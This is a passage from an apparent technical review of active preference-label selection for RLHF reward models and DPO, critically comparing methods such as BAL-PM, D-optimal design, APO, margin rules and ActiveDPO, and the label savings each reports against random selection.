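BAL-PM instead keeps the information gain of each pair, $\hat U$, and adds a bonus for prompts unlike those it has already chosen:

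$$\hat U(x,y_1,y_2) + \beta\left(\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right).$$

$D(x)$ is twice the distance from prompt $x$ to its 13th nearest neighbour in the language model's feature space, so it is large for unusual prompts. $n(x)$ is the number of prompts within that neighbourhood that BAL-PM has already chosen. The digamma function $\psi$ grows roughly like a logarithm. Apart from constants, the bracket estimates how much prompt $x$ would add to the entropy of the chosen prompts, meaning how widely they spread over the feature space. This entropy is different from the entropy of the predicted label, and estimating it requires no labels.

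Within a batch, BAL-PM updates only the counts, not the information gains, so each pick lowers the scores of similar prompts without any retraining. With the team's settings, $\beta = 0.01$ and $d = 1$, the first chosen neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01, the second by a further 0.005 and the third by 0.0033. A pair on which two reward models predict 0.4 and 0.6 has an information gain of about 0.02 in the same natural-logarithm units, so the first chosen neighbour cancels half of it.

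In the textbook formula, $d$ is the number of feature dimensions, which runs into the thousands here. Melo and colleagues tuned $d$ instead and found that small values often worked better. With $d = 4{,}096$, the first chosen neighbour would lower a prompt's score by only 0.000002, too little to discourage repeats, which may be why smaller values helped. With a small $d$, the term is better understood as a penalty on repetition than as an accurate estimate of entropy.

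### A third on Reddit posts, two thirds on news

The team measures a reward model by the average log-probability it gives to the human labels on 50,719 held-out Reddit comparisons. A model scores higher if it is confident when annotators agree and cautious when they don't, which simple accuracy ignores. BAL-PM matched random selection with 33% fewer labels, averaged over five random seeds. With frozen models of 70 billion and 140 billion parameters, the saving was 31–33%. BALD still did no better than random selection at those sizes, so richer features did not solve its problem with duplicates.

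The 68% saving measures transfer to news articles from the CNN/DM dataset. The reward model learned only from Reddit labels and was tested on 2,284 news comparisons. BAL-PM needed about a third as many Reddit labels as random selection to do equally well on news summaries, but this does not show that it would save 68% of the labels in a project that collected them on news. BALD also beat random selection on this test, though BAL-PM overtook it as labels accumulated. If random Reddit labels improve predictions on news only slowly, the resulting flat random-selection curve may also inflate the 68% figure.

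Several of the team's comparisons help to locate the source of the gain:

- Dropping the entropy term turns BAL-PM back into BALD, which saves nothing on Reddit.
- Dropping the information gain and choosing for variety alone also did worse than the full method.
- Three existing methods break up duplicates by sampling pairs at random, with higher-scoring pairs more likely. BAL-PM beat all three on both datasets.
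- Replacing information gain with the entropy of the average prediction did much worse, which Melo and colleagues put down to the high level of noise in preference labels.

The size of the saving also depends on how BAL-PM estimates entropy. It measures distances over the whole pool, whereas a simpler estimator uses only the prompts chosen so far, which are too few at first to show where the pool is dense. On Reddit, the whole-pool version needed about 20% fewer labels than the simpler one. If that figure and BAL-PM's 33% saving over random selection apply at the same level of performance, the simpler version would have saved only about 16% over random selection.

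The saving also doesn't count the 33,083 human-labelled comparisons in the validation set, which Melo and colleagues use to decide when to stop training and to tune the entropy term. That set is larger than the 24,000 labels a run collects, and a project starting from nothing wouldn't have it. Random selection benefits from the same stopping rule but has no settings to tune. The tuning may not matter much, since values of $\beta$ ten times larger or smaller still performed well and one value served every dataset and model size.

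With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM also matched a reward model trained on the entire pool, a reduction of 74%. That figure overstates the benefit of selection because it compares BAL-PM with labelling the whole pool, not with random sampling. If the 33% saving over random sampling held at that point, labelling about 36,000 randomly chosen pairs would have done as well.

### Differences in features and differences in reward

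Shen and colleagues use a Fisher-information criterion to which each pair contributes $p(1-p)\,zz^{\top}$. The criterion balances exploring the feature space against choosing comparisons whose answers are not obvious. The best pairs have a moderate difference in reward.

If the feature difference $z$ gets longer while its direction stays fixed, the reward gap $u$ grows in proportion. The information about the reward along that direction is proportional to $u^2 p(1-p)$, which peaks at a moderate gap of 2.4, where annotators prefer the better response 92% of the time. A gap of 0.5 gives about an eighth as much information because the responses barely differ, and a gap of 6 gives about a fifth as much because the annotators' choice is almost certain. An evenly split pair therefore scores highly on this criterion only when the two responses differ a lot in features whose effects on the reward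 seem to be absent or to cancel out.

In the experiments, Shen and colleagues retrain a whole network with three hidden layers after every batch, so the last-layer features change from round to round. The inputs come from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B. In each round, the algorithm picks between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates built from 500 random prompts in Anthropic's helpful or harmless dataset. An open reward model simulates the annotator.

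Over five seeds, D-optimal selection ranked responses better than random selection and five other rules, and its results varied less between runs. One of those rules was BatchBALD, which estimates the information gain of a whole batch and so should avoid duplicates. Shen and colleagues suggest that training the earlier layers in the ordinary way and estimating uncertainty only in the last layer is more robust than treating the whole network as uncertain. They report the advantage over random selection as learning curves and don't state a label saving, so their study supports BAL-PM's finding of an advantage but doesn't confirm how many labels it saves.

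D-optimal selection worked better in small batches, perhaps partly because of the shortcut used to compute it. The determinant of a whole set penalises duplicates, since a second copy adds less than the first. But finding the best set is intractable, so Shen and colleagues score each pair separately, by how much the determinant for the full candidate pool would change if that pair counted for slightly more or less. Two identical pairs get identical scores, so a large batch can include both. With smaller batches, a version of the method that accounts for earlier labels can correct for this sooner, when the model is retrained.

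The team also tested comparisons across prompts, where an annotator might judge whether a response to a tax law question answers its prompt better than a response to a recipe request answers its own. With ten responses to each of 500 prompts, there are 22,500 possible pairs within prompts but more than 12 million across them, and the feature differences are far more varied. Cross-prompt labels improved learning in most settings and for every method, most of all for the rule that picks pairs with predictions closest to 0.5.

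Comparing responses to different prompts would be harder for people than for the simulated annotator, a reward model that scores every response on one scale and so can compare any two. People would need a common scale of quality that holds across prompts. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward may change so sharply between prompts that a label on one provides little information about another. Their result shows that more varied comparisons help if annotators can make them consistently.

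### Pairs whose ranking is still unsettled

*Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (Zhao and Jun, 2026; earlier version titled *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*) argues that D-optimal design has the wrong objective because it aims to estimate the reward precisely everywhere. If a reward model only has to pick the better of two responses, learning can stop once the sign of the reward gap is clear, even if its size is not.

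Their practical rule gives every pair a confidence interval for its reward gap and picks the pair whose interval would have to shrink the most before it excluded zero. This remaining uncertainty equals the half-width of the interval minus the absolute value of the estimated gap. An invented example shows how it differs from two common rules:

| Estimated reward gap | Half-width of interval | Remaining uncertainty | Rule that picks this pair |
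|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Widest interval |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Zhao and Jun's rule |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Smallest estimated gap |

The pair with the widest interval is already ranked, because its interval lies entirely above zero, so another label would only refine the estimate. The pair with the smallest estimated gap is nearly a tie, and the model already estimates that gap precisely. Zhao and Jun use the name "uncertainty sampling" for the rule that picks this second pair.

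Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer labels than one that always picks the widest interval, at least in an artificial case. Suppose each of $d$ pairs depends on a separate unknown weight, and the reward gap is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small gap $\epsilon$. The widest-interval rule spreads its labels almost evenly and needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ of them to settle every ranking. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labeling the easy pairs once they are settled and needs on the order of $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ten pairs with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would take 1,000 labels under the first rule and 110 under the second.

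Most of the 110 would go to a pair on which annotators split 52.5% to 47.5%. Getting such a pair wrong barely hurts a language model, since the two responses are nearly equally good. Zhao and Jun defend the target by arguing that a reward model should capture the relative quality of all responses, not only find the best one. Whether that is worth the labels depends on what the reward model is for.

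Their main experiment uses the human labels in Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They take frozen features from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, choose pairs in batches of 50, and average results over 50 runs with different training and test splits. Their rule predicted held-out labels more accurately than random selection and four other baselines. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling did worse at first but later came close to their rule. This pattern fits their formula, which combines a half-width that resembles the D-optimal criterion with the estimated gap that uncertainty sampling uses.

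Zhao and Jun say D-optimal design stalls because it doesn't use the labels it collects. But their formula for it contains the current reward estimate, which depends on the labels. Their explanation works only if that estimate has little effect on the selection, for instance because most predicted probabilities are close enough to 0.5 for $p(1-p)$ to stay near a quarter. They plot the margin over random selection but don't state it as a number, either in accuracy or in labels saved.

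The paper's synthetic test of a second algorithm shows that uncertainty sampling can also fail by choosing redundant pairs. The test used 60 easy pairs that differed in varied ways and 40 hard pairs that differed in almost the same way. Uncertainty sampling concentrated on the hard pairs, so its labels gave much the same information and left many easy rankings uncertain. It did much worse than the other methods.

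### Rare prompts and the argument against uniform sampling

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) proves that drawing prompts uniformly at random can leave a constant gap between the reward of the best response and that of the response the learner chooses. With the paper's own algorithm, APO, the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of labels.

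The proof constructs a hard case with $N$ prompts and far fewer than $N$ labels. Each prompt has two responses, and the reward is linear in two features. For $N-1$ ordinary prompts, the better response differs from the worse one only in the first feature. For one odd prompt, the better response has less of the first feature and more of the second. The true reward values both features, and the second more than the first:

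$$\theta^* = \alpha\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 \\ \sqrt{3}/2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_{\text{ordinary}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad z_{\text{odd}} = \begin{pmatrix} -1/2 \\ \sqrt{3}/2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The reward gap is $\alpha/2$ for every prompt. A uniform sample will probably miss the odd prompt, and then all the labels favour the first feature. The best fit puts all its weight on that feature, $\hat\theta = (\alpha, 0)$. It ranks the responses to ordinary prompts correctly but predicts a gap of $-\alpha/2$ for the odd one, so the learner picks the wrong response there and loses $\alpha/2$ in reward. With the value of $\alpha$ that Das and colleagues use, this happens with probability at least $1 - 2T/N$ for $N$ prompts and $T$ labels, which is at least 90% for 10,000 prompts and 500 labels.

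The argument depends on some strong assumptions. Only one prompt reveals the second feature, so labels on other prompts can't help. Das and colleagues also measure the gap on the worst prompt. With 10,000 prompts, the loss is 9.2 on that prompt but averages less than 0.001 over all of them, which is too small for a win rate to detect. The gap is constant only while labels are scarce. Once there are three times as many random labels as prompts, the chance that none of them fell on that prompt drops to 5%, and a single label there corrects the error.

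The guarantee for APO doesn't cover this case either, because its bound contains a factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the scale of the rewards. In the hard case $\kappa$ is roughly $N^2$, so the bound is larger than the gap until there are far more labels than prompts. By then random selection would also have found the odd prompt. APO would still do well here, because it selects for feature differences it has not yet explored and would pick the odd prompt by its second label. The example is a good reason to cover rare kinds of prompts, but it doesn't show how much selection saves on an ordinary pool.

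In their experiments, Das and colleagues use a simpler version of APO that scores each pair by $\sqrt{z^{\top}V^{-1}z}$, where $V$ sums $zz^{\top}$ over the pairs already chosen. This formula favors variety in the feature differences and doesn't use the labels or what the reward model has learned from them. With fixed features, a developer could therefore choose the whole training set before collecting any labels. $V$ is updated only after each batch, so a batch can contain duplicates, as in BALD. For a given number of labels, accuracy was higher with smaller batches.

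Das and colleagues report their largest saving on IMDb film reviews, with GPT-2 as the language model and a sentiment classifier as the annotator, always choosing the more positive text. From a pool of 5,000 comparisons, 250 chosen by APO gave a more accurate reward model than 2,000 chosen at random, a saving of at least 87%. The task is about as favourable as possible, because the labels are consistent and depend on a single quality. On Anthropic's dialogues, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, APO again gave a more accurate reward model than random selection, but they do not report a label saving.

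### From a better reward model to a better language model

Of the four teams, only Das and colleagues trained a language model on the rewards their method had learned. The others either stopped after training the reward model or used it to pick among existing responses.

Melo and colleagues rely on earlier summarisation research in which reward models with lower validation loss led to better language models. They add a toy simulation in which prompts and responses are numbers between 0 and 1 and the reward is highest when the two sum to 1. As the training set grew, the reward model's log-likelihood and the win rate of the responses it picked rose together. But the simulation varied only the number of labels, not how they were chosen. Reward models trained on BAL-PM's labels and on random labels could have the same log-likelihood and still make different mistakes, some of which reinforcement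 learning would exploit more than others. The team leaves testing this to future work.

Shen and colleagues had each reward model pick the best of 500 responses. Models trained on D-optimally selected data picked responses with higher rewards than models trained on randomly selected data. The reward model that simulated the annotator also scored the picks. The test is demanding because one overrated response can spoil the result, but all the responses came from an unchanged language model.

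Zhao and Jun ran a smaller version of this test. Their reward models picked one of eight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two other reward models, which had played no part in the labelling, scored the picks. On average, their rule beat all five baselines with both judges and at all three label budgets, though some of the confidence intervals include zero. They report each advantage as a percentage of the baseline's gain over picking a response at random. If a random response scores 1.0 on average and the baseline's pick scores 2.0, a 10% improvement means a score of 2.1. Zhao and Jun say the effect of reward-model quality on the final language model is an open question.

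Das and colleagues trained their language models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. On the film reviews, they compared a language model trained with APO's reward model, which used 500 labels, with one trained with the best reward model from random selection, which used 2,000. The APO-trained model won 60% of the comparisons, so on this simple task the label savings extended to the language model.

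The result on Anthropic's dialogues was also 60 to 40, this time with 2,000 labels for each method. A reward model judged responses to 2,000 test prompts, so the standard error is about 1.1 points, not counting variation between PPO runs. But Das and colleagues had built the training pool to make selection matter. In that pool, 56% of pairs had a reward gap between −1 and 1, compared with about 43% in the source data. They note that random selection is more likely to hurt performance in such a pool, so the margin would probably have been smaller with the original proportions.

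## Small to moderate gains in direct preference optimization

Because ensembles take so much compute under DPO, researchers have looked for scores they can compute from a single model. Most use either the implicit reward margin or the gradient of the implicit reward, and the reported gains over random selection are usually a few percentage points. Researchers disagree about whether large or small margins make better training data, and at least one later paper describes an earlier method backwards.

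### Large margins with a few hundred labels

Muldrew and colleagues tested response entropy and the implicit reward margin on two tasks. In one, a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters continues the opening words of an IMDb film review, and the more positive continuation wins. In the other, a Pythia model with 805 million parameters summarises Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They chose GPT-4 as the simulated annotator over the cheaper GPT-3.5 after having each model judge 50 pairs twice. GPT-4 gave the same judgement both times for more than 90% of the pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5.

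In each round, the margin method scores one pair of responses for each of 4,000 random prompts (2,048 on Reddit) and sends the 128 pairs with the largest margins to GPT-4 for labeling. The team then retrains the original model with DPO on all the labels collected so far, for 50 or 70 passes through the data.

A combined method first draws eight times as many prompts (four times as many on Reddit) and keeps those with the highest response entropy.

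Selection by margin can't help with the first 128 labels. The implicit reward compares the current model with the reference model, and the two are identical before training, so every margin is zero. Win rates after 128 labels were about the same for every method. The table gives the results as percentages, averaged over nine random seeds, with standard errors. The trained model's outputs are compared with the original model's on film reviews and with summaries written by people on Reddit.

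| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Largest margin | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 128 | 67 ± 1.2 | 68 ± 1.1 | 68 ± 0.3 | 68 ± 0.4 |
| | 256 | 76 ± 0.8 | 74 ± 0.9 | 82 ± 0.5 | 81 ± 0.7 |
| | 512 | 84 ± 0.4 | 84 ± 0.9 | 87 ± 0.7 | 89 ± 0.6 |
| | 768 | 88 ± 0.4 | 89 ± 0.4 | 90 ± 0.4 | 92 ± 0.5 |
| Reddit | 128 | 51 ± 0.8 | 51 ± 1.3 | 52 ± 1.2 | 53 ± 0.6 |
| | 256 | 55 ± 1.0 | 57 ± 1.0 | 56 ± 1.2 | 55 ± 1.0 |
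| | 384 | 55 ± 0.9 | 56 ± 1.7 | 58 ± 1.0 | 59 ± 0.7 |
| | 512 | 56 ± 1.0 | 58 ± 1.0 | 60 ± 0.9 | 59 ± 1.0 |

On film reviews, the margin rule's lead is largest at 256 labels, at six points (about six times its standard error), and shrinks to two points by 768 labels. On Reddit, the lead grows from one point at 256 labels to four at 512, about three standard errors. Entropy alone makes little difference. Combining it with the margin rule adds two points at the larger film-review budgets but has no consistent effect on Reddit, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend the margin rule by itself. GPT-4 both labels the training pairs and judges the results. A 2026 retest of the method found no gain.

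These figures also allow a rough estimate of the label saving. On film reviews, the margin rule reaches an 82% win rate with 256 labels. Random selection would need about 430, based on interpolating its curve on a logarithmic axis, so the margin rule saves about 40%. At an 87% win rate, the saving falls to about 26%, with 512 labels against roughly 690.

The Reddit results don't give a useful estimate of the label savings. Random selection's win rate rises by only one point between 256 and 512 labels, ending at 56%. The margin rule reaches 56% with 256 labels, which appears to halve the labels needed, but the curve is so flat that an error of one point in either win rate could double the saving or remove it. No saving can be calculated at 58% or above, because random selection never reached those win rates.

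### Small margins with several thousand labels

In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) ranked pairs by the same margin and found that pairs with small margins work better. They used Llama 3 8B, which they had already trained with DPO on 10,000 examples from UltraFeedback, an open dataset of varied instructions. PairRM, a small open reward model, simulated the annotator. Llama wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 further prompts, giving 28 possible pairs per prompt.

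The team tested selection in two experiments. The first kept every prompt and chose the pair of responses with the smallest margin, the pair with the largest, or the first two responses. The second took a random pair for every prompt and ranked these pairs by margin across prompts. In both experiments, choosing the smallest margins beat random selection, and choosing the largest did worse than random. The win rates are against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval, a standard set of instructions, with both PairRM and GPT-4 as judges.

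When pairs were ranked across prompts, the model that received small-margin pairs first got noticeably worse as its training set grew from 15,000 pairs to the full 20,000, which added the pairs with the largest margins. The model that received large-margin pairs first improved a lot over the same stretch, when the small-margin pairs were added. Large-margin pairs therefore seem to have done some harm, beyond wasting labels. Yang and colleagues suspect that the model overfits to examples it is already confident about.

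Yang and colleagues then ran three rounds, labelling 5,000 of 10,000 candidate pairs in each. The model trained on small-margin pairs improved every round, while the one trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then declined. With 15,000 labels over three rounds, the small-margin model also beat one trained on 30,000 small-margin pairs in a single round. They credit the ranking across prompts, but the three-round model also learned from responses written by its own improved versions, and this kind of online learning saves labels even without selection.

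A last experiment compared ways of spreading the labels over the rounds. With GPT-4 as the judge, the win rate was 13.5% with most labels in the first round, 13.1% with an even split, and 12.1% with most in the last round. With PairRM as the judge, the even split was slightly ahead. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so win rates this low have a standard error of about one point, and the evidence for labelling early is weak.

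### Why the two results differ

Choosing large margins raises a label's expected weight in the DPO gradient only if the model's confident rankings are wrong more than half the time. A well-calibrated model does much better than that. Suppose it gives one response a probability $p$ of winning and is right about that probability. The label confirms the ranking with probability $p$ and then gets a weight of $1-p$. With probability $1-p$ it contradicts the ranking and gets a weight of $p$. The expected weight is

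$$p(1-p) + (1-p)p = 2p(1-p),$$

which is 0.5 for an even pair and 0.18 at $p = 0.9$, so for such a model small margins give the larger expected weight.

Yang and colleagues found that their model's ranking agreed with the annotator's on 61–63% of the pairs with the largest margins, compared with 54–55% of the pairs with the smallest. Even on the largest-margin pairs, the model was wrong more than a third of the time.

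The model in the earlier experiment may have been worse calibrated. Muldrew and colleagues say that their rule suits the early part of training, when the model's implicit ranking is still often wrong. They checked the selected batches and found many confident errors in the large-margin ones. This only partly supports their argument, because a batch of confident predictions will contain many confident errors even if most of the predictions are right. But their training procedure could well produce a badly calibrated model, because fifty passes through 128 labels would push the margins apart even if the model had learned nothing that carries over to new prompts.

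Yang and colleagues also attribute the disagreement to the starting point. Their model had been trained on 10,000 labels before selection began, while the earlier experiment started with none and stopped at 768. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies also differ in model size, task, annotator and how selective they were.

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *ACTIVEDPO*, come closest to testing it. They reran the large-margin method on larger models, with 50 new labels a round. The method did well on Gemma 2B, but on Llama-2 7B it started well and later fell below random selection. They argue that as the model improves, the large-margin pairs are increasingly ones it already ranks correctly. This explanation fits the later rounds but can't account for the good start, because every margin is zero in the first round. The good start must come from something else, such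 as the entropy filter or luck.

Two studies of labelled data suggest that the margin is a poor guide to quality. *Less is More* (2025) finds only a weak correlation between implicit margins and the margins from a separate reward model. Some pairs with a large positive implicit margin have a strongly negative external one. Yet the implicit margins of two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, correlate strongly with each other. Two models trained on the same labels may agree about a pair only because they share the same mistake.

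*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) also finds that implicit and external margins often lead to contradictory evaluations of the same data. It proposes scoring each pair by the gap between its current implicit margin and a target set by an external reward, which helps explain the dispute. Suppose the target for a pair is +3. A model with an implicit margin of +3 has nothing left to learn from the pair, one at 0 has something to learn, and one at −3 has the most to learn. The absolute margin is 3 in both the first and last cases, so the margin alone can't distinguish them before the pair is labeled.

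Choosing small-margin pairs avoids this risk, but some of those pairs are ties. PairRM can rank near-ties consistently, but human annotators may not be able to. Yang and colleagues also treat every label as equally expensive, though they acknowledge that some pairs are harder to judge than others.

### The same baseline in two directions

Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, compare their method with a baseline they call preference certainty and attribute to Muldrew and colleagues. Their appendix gives the correct margin formula but selects the pairs with the smallest values. If their code matches this description, they tested the opposite of Muldrew and colleagues' rule, which is the rule Yang and colleagues recommend. Shen and colleagues make a similar mistake in their description.

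Lin and colleagues and Xu and colleagues tested methods attributed to the same source but ranked the pairs in opposite orders, so their differing results don't show that the method depends on the model or the task. Lin and colleagues, who kept the original order, found that the method did worse than random selection on Llama-2 7B. Xu and colleagues, who reversed the order, found that it beat random selection on two of three tasks with Llama 3 8B. Their combined baseline also differs from the original. They keep twice as many prompts as they will label and cite the original paper for this choice, but that paper kept 16 or 31 times as many.

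Their results are still a useful test of the small-margin rule. They trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics questions (WebInstruct). GPT-5, given the correct answers, supplied 300 labels in each of four rounds. The table shows the small-margin rule's lead over random selection, in percentage points of test accuracy.

| Model | Test | Lead after round 1 | Lead after round 4 |
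|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| | MATH | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| | WebInstruct | +2.2 | +4.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| | MATH | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| | WebInstruct | +3.6 | +7.1 |

The round 1 column indicates the size of the noise. If the first round starts from the reference model, as the description implies, all the margins are zero and the rule cannot rank the pairs, so any lead after round 1 is due to chance. The average lead over the six rows is 1.4 points after round 1 and 2.3 points after round 4, so selection could plausibly have added at most 0.9 points.

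The problem is worse when the curves are used to compare how many labels each method needs to reach the same score. On WebInstruct, Qwen3 scored 41.3% with 300 "selected" labels, while random selection scored 40.2% with 600. This looks like a saving of more than half, even though selection could not yet have had any effect. The WebInstruct test contains 156 questions, so a 3.6-point lead is fewer than six questions. Xu and colleagues average their scores over three random seeds for generating the answers, but this does not average out variation between training runs.

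### Gradients in place of features

The method that Lin and colleagues propose, ActiveDPO, is closer to the experimental designs in the previous section. It takes the score that Das and colleagues used, $\sqrt{z^{\top}V^{-1}z}$, and replaces the features with gradients. Let $g(x,y)$ be the gradient of the implicit reward, which lists how much the reward would change if each of the model's weights moved slightly. The score of a pair is

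$$\sqrt{(g_1-g_2)^{\top}V^{-1}(g_1-g_2)},$$

where $V$ sums $(g_1-g_2)(g_1-g_2)^{\top}$ over the pairs already chosen. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, its gradient is just the feature vector, and the two scores are the same. For a full language model the gradients change during training, so the score adapts to what the model has learned.

A pair scores highly if its label would move the weights in a direction in which earlier labels have barely moved them. Unlike the approximate information gain derived from the Fisher matrix, this score has no factor of $p(1-p)$, so a pair with an obvious winner can score as highly as a close one.

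A full gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so the team computes gradients only for LoRA, a small set of added weights trained in place of the full model. They then compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers with a random projection that roughly preserves the angles and lengths the score depends on. Using more than 8,192 numbers brought no further gain. They add each chosen pair to $V$ immediately, so a second, similar pair in the same batch scores lower.

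They also scale every gradient to the same magnitude to remove a bias connected with response length. This improved results on WebGPT, a dataset of questions with long answers, but made little difference on Reddit summaries. They describe the bias inconsistently. In one place they say that longer texts have smaller gradients, so the unscaled score favours short responses, and in another they say the reverse. It isn't clear why the scaling seems to help.

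Lin and colleagues tested ActiveDPO with Gemma 2B, Qwen3 4B and Llama-2 7B on both datasets. In each round the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, giving 3,000 pairs, and ActiveDPO chose 50. A public reward model labelled the chosen pairs and also scored the trained models on 100 prompts. ActiveDPO led to higher average rewards than random selection in all six combinations of model and dataset, although the final rewards were close on Reddit with Llama-2. Its advantage in win rate appeared mainly in the last few rounds.

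The consistent direction of the results is some evidence of a gain, but its size is hard to estimate. The team reports the results only as curves, without error bars or the number of seeds, and doesn't say how many labels the method saves. The comparison with the method of Das and colleagues is also harder to interpret than the one with random selection. Their method keeps its original set of responses, while the others label new ones from the improving model, so some of the gap may be due to online learning.

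ActiveDPO has a theoretical guarantee, but it doesn't cover the models used in the experiments. With high probability, the error in the estimated reward gap is at most a multiple of the score plus a small remainder. The proof applies to very wide, fully connected networks trained with an extra penalty term in the loss. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that one step it relies on has no general proof for transformers, the architecture of language models.

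One of their side experiments supports computing the score from the model in training, as ActiveDPO does. They fine-tuned two versions of Gemma 2B on different halves of a dataset, then trained both with DPO on each of three further subsets separately. The subset that gave one version its best win rate gave the other its worst. The team had formed the subsets by grouping similar texts, so this result may largely reflect which topics were missing from each version's fine-tuning data. Even so, a selection rule that ignores the model would not account for those gaps.

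*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* describes 2025 work by Kveton and colleagues that applies D-optimal design to DPO and bounds the worst error in the logits, the reward gaps that enter the Bradley-Terry formula. The logistic curve's slope never exceeds a quarter, so an error of 0.4 in a gap shifts the predicted preference by at most ten percentage points. This bound limits how badly the model can predict a label, but it doesn't show how much the model's own responses will improve. Asghari and colleagues cite a method by Belakaria and colleagues that uses the Sharpe ratio to guide selection. In finance, that ratio is an investment's expected excess return divided by its variability.

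### Deciding whether to request a label

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) presents an algorithm that decides for each pair of responses whether to request a label. Its theory treats preference learning as a contextual dueling bandit, where a learner sees a prompt, picks two responses and observes only which one wins. The reward is assumed to be linear in $d$ features. The learner computes the width $\sqrt{z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}z}$, where $\Sigma$ plays the same role as $V$ above, and requests a label only if the width exceeds a threshold $\Gamma$.

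Each label narrows the uncertainty, so the algorithm eventually runs out of pairs above the threshold. Ignoring logarithms, the squared widths of all the labelled pairs can add up to no more than about $d$. Each one contributes at least $\Gamma^2$, so there can be at most about $d/\Gamma^2$ labels. Ji and colleagues set $\Gamma$ to roughly $\Delta/\sqrt{d}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest reward gap between a best response and any worse one. The number of labels is then at most about

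$$\frac{d}{\Gamma^2} \approx \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2},$$

however many comparisons the learner sees. In this idealised problem the saving over labelling everything grows without limit. But halving $\Delta$ quadruples the bound, and a language model can usually write two responses of almost equal quality, which would make $\Delta$ tiny.

The practical version, ADPO, requests labels only for comparisons the model is uncertain about. For the rest, it trains on the model's own predictions as labels. On a dataset of 62,000 comparisons, with the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, ADPO requested about half the labels and scored 0.35% higher than ordinary DPO on a standard set of knowledge and reasoning tests.

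This saves about half the labels compared with labelling the whole dataset. Measuring the saving over random selection would require a comparison with ordinary DPO trained on a random half. The result also combines selection with self-labelling, which a developer could also use on the data left unlabelled after random selection. Knowledge tests are also a weak measure of preference training, which often changes how a model responds more than what it knows.

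An ablation by Xu and colleagues shows that self-labelling can account for most of a gain. Their method, CoAct, samples eight answers to each question and measures how often they agree. Half of the label budget goes to the questions with the least agreement, and the other half to questions whose answers agree but that look unlike the ones the model has already got right. CoAct then trains the model on its own majority answers for many of the remaining questions, and also writes new questions. The table gives the accuracy of Llama 3 8B after four rounds, in percent.

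| Method | GSM8K | MATH | WebInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 34.6 | 12.1 | 9.6 |
| CoAct's selection only | 36.4 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Full CoAct | 43.6 | 14.5 | 16.0 |

Selection accounts for only 1.8 points of the nine-point lead on GSM8K and none of the lead on MATH. It accounts for more than half of the lead on WebInstruct, but that figure is unreliable because it is based on only 156 questions.

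Xu and colleagues also estimate that if a fraction $\epsilon$ of the self-labels are wrong at random, each counts as $(1-2\epsilon)^2$ of a correct label. In CoAct's first round on GSM8K, Llama 3 trained on 300 labelled pairs and 565 self-labelled ones, and GPT-5 agreed with about 80% of the preferences the model had constructed. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, each self-label counts as 0.36 of a correct label, so the 565 would add the equivalent of about 200 labels. This is probably an overestimate, because a model's mistakes about its own answers are systematic, not random. The derivation also gives only an upper bound on the information in a self-label, while the guarantee built on it would need a lower bound.

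Selection can also apply to prompts alone. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same bandit problem but lets the learner choose which prompts to collect feedback on, because labels on some prompts are more informative about what a good model should do. The paper proves a polynomial worst-case bound on regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best response, and extends the method to language models.

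### Label savings and gains at equal budgets

The table below lists savings in labels separately from gains at the same number of labels. The film-review savings are the interpolated values calculated above. Only Muldrew and colleagues repeated the whole cycle of selection and training with several seeds and gave standard errors, so theirs is the only gain whose reliability readers can check directly. That gain comes from training models with fewer than a billion parameters on at most 768 labels.

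| Study | Label saving over random selection | Gain over random selection with equal labels | Seeds and error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues, film reviews | About 40% at a win rate of 82%, 26% at 87% | 2–6 points of win rate, from 256 labels on | Nine seeds, standard errors |
| Muldrew and colleagues, Reddit | No reliable ratio | 1–4 points of win rate, from 256 labels on | Nine seeds, standard errors |
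| Yang and colleagues, smallest margins | Not stated | Higher win rates, shown as curves | Not stated for the win rates |
| Lin and colleagues, ActiveDPO | Not stated | Higher average reward in six settings, shown as curves | Not stated |
| Xu and colleagues, smallest-margin baseline | Not stated | −1.0 to +7.1 points of accuracy after 1,200 labels | Three seeds for generating test answers |
| Ji and colleagues, ADPO | Not stated (about half against labelling everything) | Not stated | Not stated for the main result |

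## Studies that find no gain over random selection

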